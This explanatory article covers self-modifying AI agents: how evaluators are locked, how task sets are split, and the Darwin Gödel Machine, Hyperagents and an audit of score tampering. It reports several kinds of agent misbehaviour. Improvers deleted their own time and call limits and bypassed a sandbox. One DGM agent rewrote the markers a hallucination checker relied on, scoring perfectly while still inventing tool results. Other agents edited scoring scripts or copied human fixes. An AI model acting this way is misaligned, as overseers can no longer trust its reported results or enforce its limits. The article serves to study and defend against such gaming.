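# Self-modifying agents with a fixed evaluator: building the sandbox and testing frozen changes on held-out tasks

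## What the agent may edit and what stays fixed

An AI agent consists of a large language model, called the base model, and the software that lets it act, called the harness. The harness includes the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, its memory, and the strategy code, which determines what to try, in what order, and when to retry or stop. The kind of self-modifying agent that became common in 2025 and 2026 rewrites its own harness but leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining the model.

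Engineers used to do this tuning by hand, reading transcripts of failed runs and patching whatever had gone wrong. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress then depends on how many transcripts an engineer can read. Handing the work to the agent removes that limit, but something still has to decide whether the rewritten harness is better than the old one. That decision means little if the agent can also rewrite the evaluator, so the system is divided into an editable part and a locked part. The agent may change the editable part, which consists of the harness files. It cannot write to the locked part, which contains the evaluator (the tasks, the answers, the scoring programs and the records of past scores).

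### One round of the loop

The running example is a coding agent that fixes bugs in Python projects. Its developers have 600 tasks, each with a project, a bug report, and hidden tests that a correct fix passes.

Each round starts with the agent attempting some of these tasks under its current harness. The system saves a transcript of every attempt (the model's messages, the commands it ran, and their output), and the scoring program records whether the attempt passed or failed.

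A language model, often the agent's own, then reads the failures. A single failure is poor evidence, since the model may have mistyped something it would get right next time. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups failed attempts before anyone proposes a repair. Two attempts go in the same group only if they match in what the scoring program rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general mechanism behind the failure. Two timeouts can therefore fall into different groups if the agent kept repeating a broken command in one and never stopped reading files in the other. Some groups suggest no repair because the task was too hard for the model and no change to the harness would have helped.

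With the groups in hand, the model edits the harness. Each complete changed version is a candidate. The evaluator runs the candidate on tasks and scores it, and a locked procedure, the gate, accepts or rejects it. Then the next round begins from whatever harness survived. Xia and colleagues write the selection step that most such systems share as

next harness = the H with the highest Ŝ(H), among all candidates and the current harness

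Ŝ(H) = (1 / kN) × the sum of the scores of all runs

where N is the number of tasks and k the number of times the agent attempts each one. Repeated attempts matter because a language model does not behave the same way twice. The current harness competes too, so a round without an improvement changes nothing.

### A prompt edit, a tool edit and a strategy edit

A small experiment by Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, contains one clear example of each kind of edit. They started from a harness of 142 lines of Python for fixing bugs, with a limit of 12 turns per task. (A separate, stronger model wrote the edits, so this was not strictly an agent editing itself, but the edits are of the same kind.)

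The agent sometimes declared a task finished without changing any code. The prompt edit added a file of rules whose first line forbade finishing with an empty or untested change. But on tasks from a project not used in the search, the share of runs that stopped without a tested change rose from 15% to 30%.

The tool edit used code to address the same fault. The revised tool rejected the "finish" command whenever the agent had changed nothing. It also showed long files one window at a time and shortened long command outputs. The edit passed the gate, and the agent no longer finished without making changes.

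The strategy edit raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. Accuracy jumped on the tasks that had prompted the edit but fell on the gate's separate tasks, where the agent also exceeded its allowance of 110,000 tokens per task, so the gate rejected the edit. There were only eight gate tasks, so the drop in accuracy may have come from a single task. The finished harness, with its accepted edits to context handling, tools and final checks, solved 16 of 40 unseen tasks, against 2 of 40 for the original.

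### What has to stay the same

A higher score is evidence that an edit helped only if nothing else changed between the two measurements. Zhang and colleagues hold the model and the evaluator fixed so that they can attribute changes in the results to the harness.

The exact version of the base model has to stay fixed. Shah and Kathrotia moved one of their finished harnesses, an unrestricted rewrite, from Gemini 3.8 Flash to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon without editing it, and its score on the unseen tasks fell from 42.5% to 30%.

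The tasks and the budget need the same care. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Its maintainers had repaired 28 of them since the previous version, so scores on the two versions measure different things. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also let a model attempt each task five times and pick its own best answer, which raised the average score over three models from 68.2% to 72.3% with no change to the harness. An edit that gives the agent more attempts, turns or tokens can therefore look like a better design. The unrestricted rewrite in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment had raised the turn limit to 28 and used almost four times as many tokens per task as the original harness.

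The scoring programs must stay fixed because an agent that could edit them could raise its score without getting better at the tasks. The score records must stay fixed too, because later rounds compare new candidates with earlier scores. The machines' performance can still change, and a slower server causes more timeouts. Xia and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the original harness again in the same period as the new ones.

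### Why the evaluator is out of the agent's reach

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after its internal search routine finds a mathematical proof that switching to the new code yields higher utility than keeping the old code. It may even change its utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. The program must therefore pass over every improvement it cannot prove, and nobody knows how to prove that a new line in a prompt will help a language model fix bugs. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, relied on measurement instead, undoing self-modifications unless the rate of reward had increased since they were made. Current systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine also accept a measured score in place of a proof.

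The exchange makes self-modification practical, but it stops protecting the standard used to judge changes. The Gödel machine uses its existing utility function to evaluate any proposal to change that function. A loop that keeps whatever scores higher has no such check, so it will keep an edit that raises the score by changing the scoring as readily as one that improves the work. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose one edit in a hundred happens to make the scoring script count a crashed test as a pass. That candidate gets the best score of the round, the loop keeps it, and every later version inherits the fault.

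*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents try to change a scoring script they can edit. The agents edited machine-learning code, rather than their own harness, to raise a test score, and the folder they worked in also held the script that computed that score. Without being told to, they proposed a change to the script in half of the runs. Computing the score from a clean copy outside the folder prevented such changes from affecting the result but increased running time by roughly 25% to 31%. The study covered only three tasks and two small models, so the rate may not generalize. The rate was the same for both models, but it pools two agent designs that ran equally often, so one design may account for most of the proposed changes.

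A second result from the same study is more robust. Atinafu and Cohen wrote a scripted attacker that both altered the scoring script and read the test data during training. Scoring with the clean copy defeated the altered script but did not stop the attacker from reading the test data, which it did in every run. Blocking access to the test files stopped the reading but not the altered script. Only both measures together brought the attacker's success to zero. Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach therefore means preventing it from reading the answers as well as from editing the scorer.

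### Three ways a score can mislead

Tampering is an edit that corrupts how the system produces, scores, selects, records or passes on results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a large, mostly harmless edit in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. Locking the evaluator and its records protects against such edits.

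In scorer gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring rule without changing the evaluator. Citing earlier studies, Shah and Kathrotia report that agents on bug-fixing benchmarks routinely search a project's version history for a human programmer's fix and copy it. The copied fix passes the hidden tests, and the scorer correctly reports this. Restricting access to the evaluator doesn't help, because the agent never tampers with it. The developers have to repair the task instead, here by deleting the version history, as Shah and Kathrotia did in their own experiment.

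An agent can overfit to the tasks it saw even if the scorer is neither corrupted nor flawed. A rule such as "in this project, look in the parser first" may help with a dozen bugs but be useless for all others. Xia and colleagues also attribute overfitting to candidates that scored well by luck and to complexity that builds up because it helps on the familiar tasks. When they ran four earlier harness-editing methods on benchmarks of office work, the methods kept little of their gain outside the tasks they had searched on, and several finished below the original harness.

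The line between gaming and overfitting is not always clear. For example, a harness that stores the answers to known tasks could count as gaming or as extreme overfitting. The distinction still matters in practice because fresh tasks expose overfitting but may not expose gaming. If every project comes with its version history, an agent that copies fixes from that history will do well on new tasks too.

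### Search, validation and test sets

Fresh tasks are the remedy for overfitting, but they are hard to keep fresh. The simplest arrangement uses two sets of tasks. The agent studies its results and transcripts on the search set and proposes edits. The gate scores each candidate on a validation set, and the agent sees at most a summary of those results.

Validation scores are useful for choosing a candidate, but the winner's score tends to overestimate its true performance because the gate picked it for scoring high on those same tasks. The score of a single candidate fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this one of the most difficult points about validation.

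In the running example, suppose the coding agent has an even chance of solving each of the 200 validation tasks. Its score will typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points through chance alone. If the agent then proposes 20 candidates that also have an even chance on every task, the best of them will score 56% to 57% on average. The developers would see a gain of more than six points even though the agent had not improved. Later rounds can add to the error when they build on earlier validation results, and theorists have derived bounds on how much information leaks from a reused validation set.

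So the developers need a third set, the test set, which serves neither for proposing edits nor for choosing among them. Before they run it they freeze the candidate: they fix its exact files, the model version and all settings, and record a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if any file did. For the coding agent they divide the 600 tasks at random, once, before the first round:

| Set | Tasks | What the agent sees | What the results are for |
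| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 200 | Results and full transcripts | Deciding what to edit |
| Validation | 200 | At most an overall score | Accepting or rejecting candidates |
| Test | 200 | Nothing | Measuring the frozen candidate |

The name a paper gives a task set is not a reliable guide to how the set is used. Zhang and colleagues call one of their two sets "held-out", but it is a validation set, because their gate accepts an edit only if the score falls on neither set and rises on at least one. The agent never sees the transcripts from this set, but the gains on it are still biased upward because its scores were used to select the edits.

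A true test set can stop giving unbiased estimates in the same way. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, warns that test data which guide later choices become an implicit part of training. The textbook's example is a researcher who dislikes one method's test result, tries another method, and adopts it because it scores better on the test set. The same thing would happen with the coding agent if its developers ran the 200 test tasks, found the result disappointing, gave the agent ten more rounds, ran the tasks again, and chose between the two versions by their test scores. The tasks would then be a second validation set, and the developers would need new ones to get an unbiased estimate for the version they chose.

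## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: agents that rewrite their own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, took a program that improves other programs and applied it to itself. The program, which they call an improver, receives a piece of code and a function that scores such code. It asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can receive itself as input. Its own score is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of small algorithmic tasks:

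score of improver I = (1 / n) × the sum, over n tasks, of the score of the solution that I returns

In each round the current improver rewrites itself to raise this number, and the rewritten version runs the next round. The language model, the tasks and the scoring functions stay the same.

With GPT-4, one to three rounds of this improved results on new instances of the task used in the search, which was to recover a hidden rule from noisy bit strings. Results got worse with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One of the GPT-4 improvers also helped on tasks not used in the search, scoring 75.1% on a set of logic puzzles, against 21.2% for the original improver.

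Zelikman and colleagues also report that the generated code sometimes bypassed a sandbox, and they measured how often. At first they wrote the limits on running time and model calls into the improver's own prompt, which it could edit, and later versions of the improver deleted the limits. The researchers then moved them into the scoring function and its description.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

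Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied a similar idea to a whole coding agent. Their system, the DGM, starts with a deliberately simple agent written in Python. It has one short prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting entire files. They ran the DGM separately on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, where the agent fixes reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages.

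The loop in the previous section kept only one harness at a time. The DGM instead keeps an archive of every working version it has produced. Each iteration starts by drawing a parent from the archive at random, with probability

p = w / (the sum of w over all eligible agents)

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the system has rarely used as parents. Consider an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children. Its weight w is 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has four children, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice that of the weaker one. Every agent keeps some chance of selection unless its score is already perfect.

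Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, makes a diagnosis by reading the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. The record contains the transcript, the problem description, the parent's attempted fix, the hidden tests and the test results. The model then proposes a single improvement that should help on any project and writes it up as a bug report about the agent.

The parent then receives this report as a coding task and edits its own code to produce a new candidate. The claim that the DGM improves itself depends on this step. Fixing bugs and editing its own harness are both programming, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at rewriting itself.

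Testing every candidate on the full benchmark would be expensive, so the DGM tests in stages. On SWE-bench, a candidate first attempts 10 tasks, which shows whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to another 140, for a total of 200. Polyglot has only two stages, of 10 and 50 tasks.

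A candidate enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of candidates could still edit one. There is no minimum score, so a candidate can enter even if it scores lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A gate that rejected every drop in score would have ended the lineage before it reached that agent.

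The agent could edit its main program file and its folders of tools, prompts and helper functions. It could not edit the base models, the benchmark, the diagnosis step, or the rules for the archive and parent selection. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say they kept the archive and parent selection rules fixed to save computation, and they suggest letting agents edit them in future work.

### What the DGM gained

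After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. OpenHands, an open-source agent built by people, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same family of base model. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

A human engineer might have written many of the edits behind these gains. One version tried again if its fix was empty or changed only test files. Another could view a file a few lines at a time and replace an exact piece of text, whereas the original agent had to overwrite the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose the best. The higher-scoring agents also cost more to run than the original, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation per task.

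Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. In the version without self-improvement, the original agent writes every edit, however good its descendants have become. The version without an archive always continues from the latest working agent, even if that agent is worse than the one before. The "greedy" version keeps the archive but always picks the best agent as the parent.

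| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edit the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Always editing the latest agent gave almost no improvement, but that is a weak baseline because one bad edit damages every later agent. The greedy version is closer to the loop in the previous section, and it reached about 40% on SWE-bench. Keeping weaker agents available as parents may therefore add about ten percentage points, as may letting improved agents write the edits.

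The size of either effect is uncertain. The paper repeats only the full DGM run on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full DGM also cost more, at about $22,000 for a two-week run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive. Running 60 tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot with the smaller model o3-mini, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

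### Which tasks served for both selection and reporting

The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same 200 SWE-bench tasks for all three purposes that the previous section assigned to separate sets. It sent records of failed tasks to o1 for diagnosis, used scores to select parent agents, and reported the best agent's score on those tasks as the headline result. The 38.0% score on Polyglot has the same problem, so neither score is an unbiased estimate of how well the final agent would do on new tasks.

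Selection luck can explain only part of the rise from 20% to 50%. In the previous section's example, picking the best of 20 equally good candidates on 200 tasks added about six points. Overfitting is harder to exclude, particularly since o1 saw the hidden tests for the tasks it diagnosed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and the edits and found no stored solutions or other signs that agents had memorized specific tests. Reading would catch an answer copied into the code, but it would not distinguish a tool that happens to suit two or three projects in the search set from one that is more generally useful.

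Better evidence comes from the full Polyglot benchmark, where the researchers ran only the original agent and the best one, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The benchmark's 225 tasks include the ones from the search. If the best agent again solved 38% of the 50 selection tasks, it solved about 29% of the other 175, about twice the original agent's rate on the full benchmark.

The researchers also ran the best agent from each benchmark on the other. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the agent evolved on Polyglot. This is the cleanest result in the study because the Polyglot tasks played no part in that agent's selection. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent, but with 200 tasks this small gain could be due to chance.

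Changing the base model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the original agent 19.0%, but both were tested on the same 200 tasks that had guided the search. On Polyglot, the evolved harness had more than doubled o3-mini's score, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but gains of about one point are weak support. Both Claude models already scored above 30% with the original harness, so the search may mostly have fixed problems o3-mini had with its tools.

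### A hallucination check that the agent could switch off

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the DGM to prevent what they call hallucinated tool use. After long transcripts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its output without running any tool. In one case it made up the output of six tests and reported that all of them had passed. The researchers scored each agent by how well it prevented this behavior.

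The check relied on markers that the harness added to the record of a call whenever a tool really ran. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent got up to one point for a log without such imitations, and up to two if the model also used real tools in every call. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

The DGM ran for 150 iterations and produced two high-scoring agents. One reached 1.67 with what the researchers consider a real but partial solution. The edits in its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried ways of handling false ones, such as removing them from the model's output. The other agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had replaced the markers that the checker searched for with a differently structured record of each tool call, so the checker reported no hallucinations even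 though the model was still inventing tool results.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, because agents had exploited the score more often when they could read those functions. They had also told the agent not to change the markers. Although the agent could not change the evaluator, it could edit the code that wrote the markers the evaluator relied on, because that code was in the agent's main program file.

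This is tampering by the definitions in the previous section, because the edit corrupted how the system recorded its results. The comments in the new code describe a routine format change, and the edit alone doesn't show whether defeating the check was intentional. A safer design would have a locked program run the tools for the agent and keep its own record of every call. The checker could then compare the calls reported in the model's output with those that actually ran. Researchers have since audited runs of both the DGM and its successor, Hyperagents, for edits that corrupt the score.

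### Hyperagents: the procedure that writes edits becomes editable

The DGM depends on its benchmark being about programming. If the task were reviewing scientific papers, an agent could become a better reviewer without becoming any better at editing code. The diagnosis step is also written for coding agents, and the DGM cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by combining a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent reads past results and edits the program's code, including its own.

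In the starting version, the task agent makes a single model call and returns the response. The meta agent has a shell and a file editor, and its main instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. It has access to earlier agents, their results on the training tasks and the number of iterations left, but it gets no instructions from a separate model on what to fix.

The archive works much as it does in the DGM, but the formula for choosing parents replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three best scores so far. This keeps selection sensitive to differences among the best agents as scores rise.

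The agent cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the base models, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues lock these for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to make runs comparable. Generated code runs in containers that limit time, memory and processing and block general access to outside networks. Neither part of the agent can reach the test tasks. The researchers note that this prevents leaks from the test set but does not stop an agent from gaming the training score.

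The separation of tasks is also better than in the DGM, though it varies by field:

- For coding, 60 Polyglot tasks serve for both editing and selection, and the reported result covers the full benchmark.
- For paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. There are 100 tasks each for training, validation and testing, and the validation scores determine the choice of parents and of the final agent.
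- For robotics, the agent writes a reward function, the formula that tells a learning algorithm what behaviour to reinforce. The algorithm then trains a simulated four-legged robot with it. The training task is to walk forward, and the test task is to raise the robot's body as high as possible. There is no validation set.

The researchers ran each method five times and report medians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. They searched on paper review and robotics in the same runs. The table also includes the original DGM, a version of it whose diagnosis prompt they rewrote by hand for the new fields, and solutions designed by people.

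| Result on the final evaluation | Starting agent | Hyperagents | Original DGM | DGM adapted by hand | Human design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding (full Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 (0.231–0.280) | 0.307 | – | – |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.630 |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) | 0.348 |

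In coding, Hyperagents roughly tripled the starting score. The DGM finished higher but also started higher, at 0.142. The full benchmark includes the 60 tasks used in the search, so 0.267 is not a pure test score.

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement in judgement. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so the scorer could not read them. An early edit fixed this by telling the model to answer with exactly "accept" or "reject". One later agent accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, so always giving the same answer in the correct format would score about 0.5. Better baselines for the improvement in judgement are this 0.5 and the human-designed reviewer's 0.630, which lies within the confidence interval for Hyperagents. The score also depends on agreement with past decisions, which are public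 and which the base model may have partly memorized.

The robotics gain is small in absolute terms but comes from a different behaviour. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348, while the agents from Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump. A reward function for walking does not produce jumping, so an agent could not succeed by reusing its answer from training. However, this is a single test task with one robot.

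Hyperagents scored higher than the hand-adapted DGM on both paper review and robotics, but neither difference was statistically significant. The more reliable finding is that the system reached at least a similar level without anyone rewriting the diagnosis step. The full system scored significantly higher than both a version in which the original meta agent wrote every edit (0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on robotics) and a version without the archive (0.0 and 0.116).

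The meta agents had added several tools for their own work. One kept a history of scores and calculated trends, another stored notes on which versions had done well and why, and a third warned when nearly all predictions fell into one class. The agent can edit the files that hold these histories and notes. An error in them could mislead the agent in its next edit, but it would not change the official scores that decide which agents become parents.

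Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether such additions help in a new field, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They held each meta agent fixed and had it produce 50 new task agents. The original meta agent gained nothing in the median run, while meta agents from the earlier searches gained 0.630 on the test set. Combining an evolved meta agent with the original task agent gave nearly the same gain, 0.620, so the benefit came from the meta agent, which writes the edits. But the gain includes fixing the output format, which had again caused the starting task agent to score zero. When the meta agents were allowed to keep changing for 200 iterations, an evolved starting point led to 0.640 and the original one to 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The evolved meta agents may mainly save time at the beginning.

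A final experiment also let the newest agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In all five runs, the agents soon invented rules that gave a bonus to rarely used parents, as the hand-written formula does. The average test score over paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written one, and none of these differences was significant. So there is no evidence yet that an editable rule improves on a good fixed one. An editable rule also carries a risk that the locked evaluator cannot remove, because an agent that controls the choice of parents can favour its own descendants whatever they score.

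## An audit of edits that corrupted the score

The edit that defeated the hallucination check in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) looked like a routine change to the log format. A reader had to know what the checker searched for to recognize the problem, and a run of 80 or more iterations produces more code than most people will read that closely. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) tested whether language models can do this reading. They planted known tampering in real code changes and measured how often various models spotted it. Then they used one of those models to search the released runs of the DGM, Hyperagents and three other systems.

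The audit's definition of tampering covers both edits that produce an illusory gain and edits that break a rule about how results should be produced, for example by leaving records incomplete. An edit can therefore count as tampering even if it never raises a score.

### Two labels for each edit

Wang, Zhang and Shao give each tampering edit two labels. One is the role of the code that the edit changes. The five roles are easiest to see in the running example, the coding agent that fixes bugs:

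| Role | What the code does | An edit that would corrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution | Runs the agent on its tasks | Reuses a saved fix but reports a new attempt |
| Evaluation | Scores the results | Counts a crashed test as a pass |
| Selection | Decides which version survives | Adds a bonus to the newest version's score |
| Recording | Saves transcripts and scores | Deletes failed attempts from the score file |
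| Propagation | Passes results and lessons to later versions | Copies only the successes into the notes for the next round |

The other label is the obligation that the edit violates. There are seven obligations, and they include the following:

- Authorization: code does only what it has permission to do. An edit that lets the agent open the hidden tests violates this.
- Provenance: it is possible to trace a result to its real source. Saving test output that the model made up as if it came from a test run violates this.
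- Completeness: nothing that should count is missing. An average that leaves out crashed tasks is incomplete.
- Procedural integrity: the required steps take place. An edit might skip the second of two required test runs.
- Representational fidelity: the record matches what happened. A log that shows a timeout as a normal finish does not.

Both labels matter because the same violation can need different repairs. If the scoring code leaves out crashed tasks, the developers can recompute the average from the saved attempts. They can't do this if the recording code deleted those attempts.

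### Planting edits with a known answer

Real runs come with no list of which edits tamper with the score, so there is nothing to check an auditor against. Wang, Zhang and Shao made such a list by inserting their own edits into changes taken from real runs of self-improving agents. They wrote these edits in pairs, matching each edit that tampers with the score to a benign one. For example, the tampering edit might leave timeouts out of an average, while the benign one moves the same calculation to another function. The auditor sees the complete change, including the planted edits, and the earlier version of every file involved.

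In the classification task, the auditor is told which lines to look at. It decides whether they are tampering and, if so, assigns the two labels. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% of its decisions correct, while the weakest prompted model got 53.7%. F1 combines how much tampering an auditor catches with how often its alarms are right. On this measure, fastText, a simple classifier that relies on the words in a text, did worse than random guessing, so the planted edits are hard to recognize from vocabulary alone.

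The localization task is closer to a real audit because the auditor has to find the suspicious lines itself. Two numbers describe the result:

recall = planted tampering edits found / all planted tampering edits

false-positive rate = planted benign edits flagged / all planted benign edits

GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model from OpenAI, found 74.9% of the tampering (its recall) and flagged 6.3% of the benign edits (its false-positive rate). The larger GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampering but flagged about 9% of the benign edits. Both rates are averages over the changes. The researchers chose Luna for the real runs because it cost 3.2% as much as Sol on this task.

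A high recall means little if the false positive rate is also high. Fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on the task raised its recall from 48.2% to 83.4%, close to the best results, but the tuned model also flagged 81.2% of the benign edits. It could perhaps serve as a first filter, though reviewers would still have to read most of the edits.

All the auditors were worse at assigning the labels than at spotting tampering. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a missed edit counts as wrong on both labels. The categories also overlap. The DGM's change to its log markers clearly belongs to the recording role, but the obligation it violated could be either provenance or representational fidelity.

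### What the audit found in released runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao then ran Luna on every iteration of the main published runs of five systems. Besides the DGM and Hyperagents, they included ADAS, which searches for new agent designs, and AFlow, which generates workflows for agents. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that does not rewrite its own harness, but they included it as a boundary case because its agents do edit their task folders and shared settings.

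| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | – |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is the number of findings from an agent's whole ancestry that were still active in it, averaged over runs. The published ADAS files do not have enough information to reconstruct which version came from which. In Hyperagents and the DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The two systems at the bottom of the table ran for 20 iterations or fewer, so they also had less time to accumulate findings.

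The DGM and Hyperagents favour parents with high scores, so an edit that doesn't lower the score can easily survive, including a harmless one that Luna flagged by mistake. False alarms therefore accumulate along a lineage just as tampering does, so the 5.2 findings in the best Hyperagents versions don't show that selection favoured tampering. Testing that would require comparing how often findings occur in surviving and abandoned lineages.

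The systems also differed in what Luna flagged. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents. Recording code stood out in the DGM, at 30%, and execution code in ADAS, at 42%. Wang, Zhang and Shao conclude that an audit focused on a single role or obligation would miss much of the tampering in other designs.

### How many of these findings could be false alarms

A false-positive rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to single edits, whereas the table counts whole iterations. Suppose a completely clean change contains ten separate edits, and Luna has a 6.3% chance of flagging each one independently of the others. Then

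chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 ≈ 0.48

so Luna would flag about 48% of clean changes.

If an audit covered 100 changes with ten harmless edits each, and 20 of those changes also contained one tampering edit, Luna would flag about 38 of the 80 clean changes and about 17 of the 20 tampered ones. The measured tampering rate would be about 55% when the true rate was 20%, and most of the flagged changes would be clean.

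The same formula gives the number of harmless edits per change that would produce each system's rate without any tampering: about 29 for ADAS, 20 for Hyperagents, 15 for the DGM, 5 for ScientistOne and 3 for AFlow. The ranking in the table may therefore partly reflect how much code each system changes per iteration.

False alarms may explain less than this. The benign edits in the corpus are counterparts of tampering edits, so they may look more suspicious than ordinary code, and Luna's error rate on ordinary edits may be below 6.3%. One misunderstanding may also produce several false alarms in the same change, which would leave more clean changes without any. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some real cases too.

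Independent false alarms also fit the ADAS results poorly. With an average of 1.12 findings per iteration, chance would leave about a third of the iterations without a finding, but only 15% had none. Many of the findings must have had a more regular cause. ADAS may have repeated the same kind of tampering throughout the run, or Luna may have misread the same harmless pattern each time.

Only people reading the code can settle which it was. Wang, Zhang and Shao inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand, to see whether its performance on planted edits carried over. But the rates in the table count everything Luna flagged, including findings nobody checked. They are a better measure of how many changes deserve a closer look than of how many contain tampering.

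### What a confirmed finding would still leave open

Even when a careful reader confirms that an edit corrupted the score, this doesn't show that the model was trying to cheat. A model may write a score-averaging function that leaves out crashed tasks by mistake, because they return no score, and the average looks the same as if it had left them out on purpose. The transcript of the edit can help distinguish the two if it includes the model's discussion of its reasons.

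A finding also doesn't mean that a published score is wrong. This matters most for Hyperagents, where most findings concerned evaluation code. If Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' locks on the evaluator held, the flagged code was not the official scorer. It may have been code the agents wrote for their own use, such as score trackers, where an error doesn't affect the official score.

Even with the locks, a correct scorer can receive false information, as in the DGM's hallucination check, where the agent controlled the log that the checker read. An auditor therefore has to check, for each finding, whether the official scorer relied on anything the edited code produced. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues released their prompts, tool calls, code changes and results, so outsiders can trace this. A more direct test would be to remove the edit from the final agent and see whether its score falls on the same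 tasks. But the score could also fall because the edit did something useful, so someone would still have to look at the individual results.

### Comparing the reported score with a true one

The surest way to show that tampering inflated a score is to calculate the score twice, once with the code the agent could edit and once with a clean copy. Atinafu and Cohen built their benchmark, RewardHackingAgents, around this comparison. In their study, described earlier, agents proposed changes to the scoring script in half of the runs.

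The benchmark's three machine-learning tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the task folder. The system records whether the agent changed the scoring script, which files the training code opened, and what score the script reported.

Atinafu and Cohen compared four levels of protection. For each level and each of the two language models, they ran a scripted attacker 120 times and ordinary agents 240 times. The results were the same for both language models:

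| Protection | Attacker corrupts the score | Attacker reads test data in training | Ordinary agents corrupt the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean copy of the scorer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test files blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

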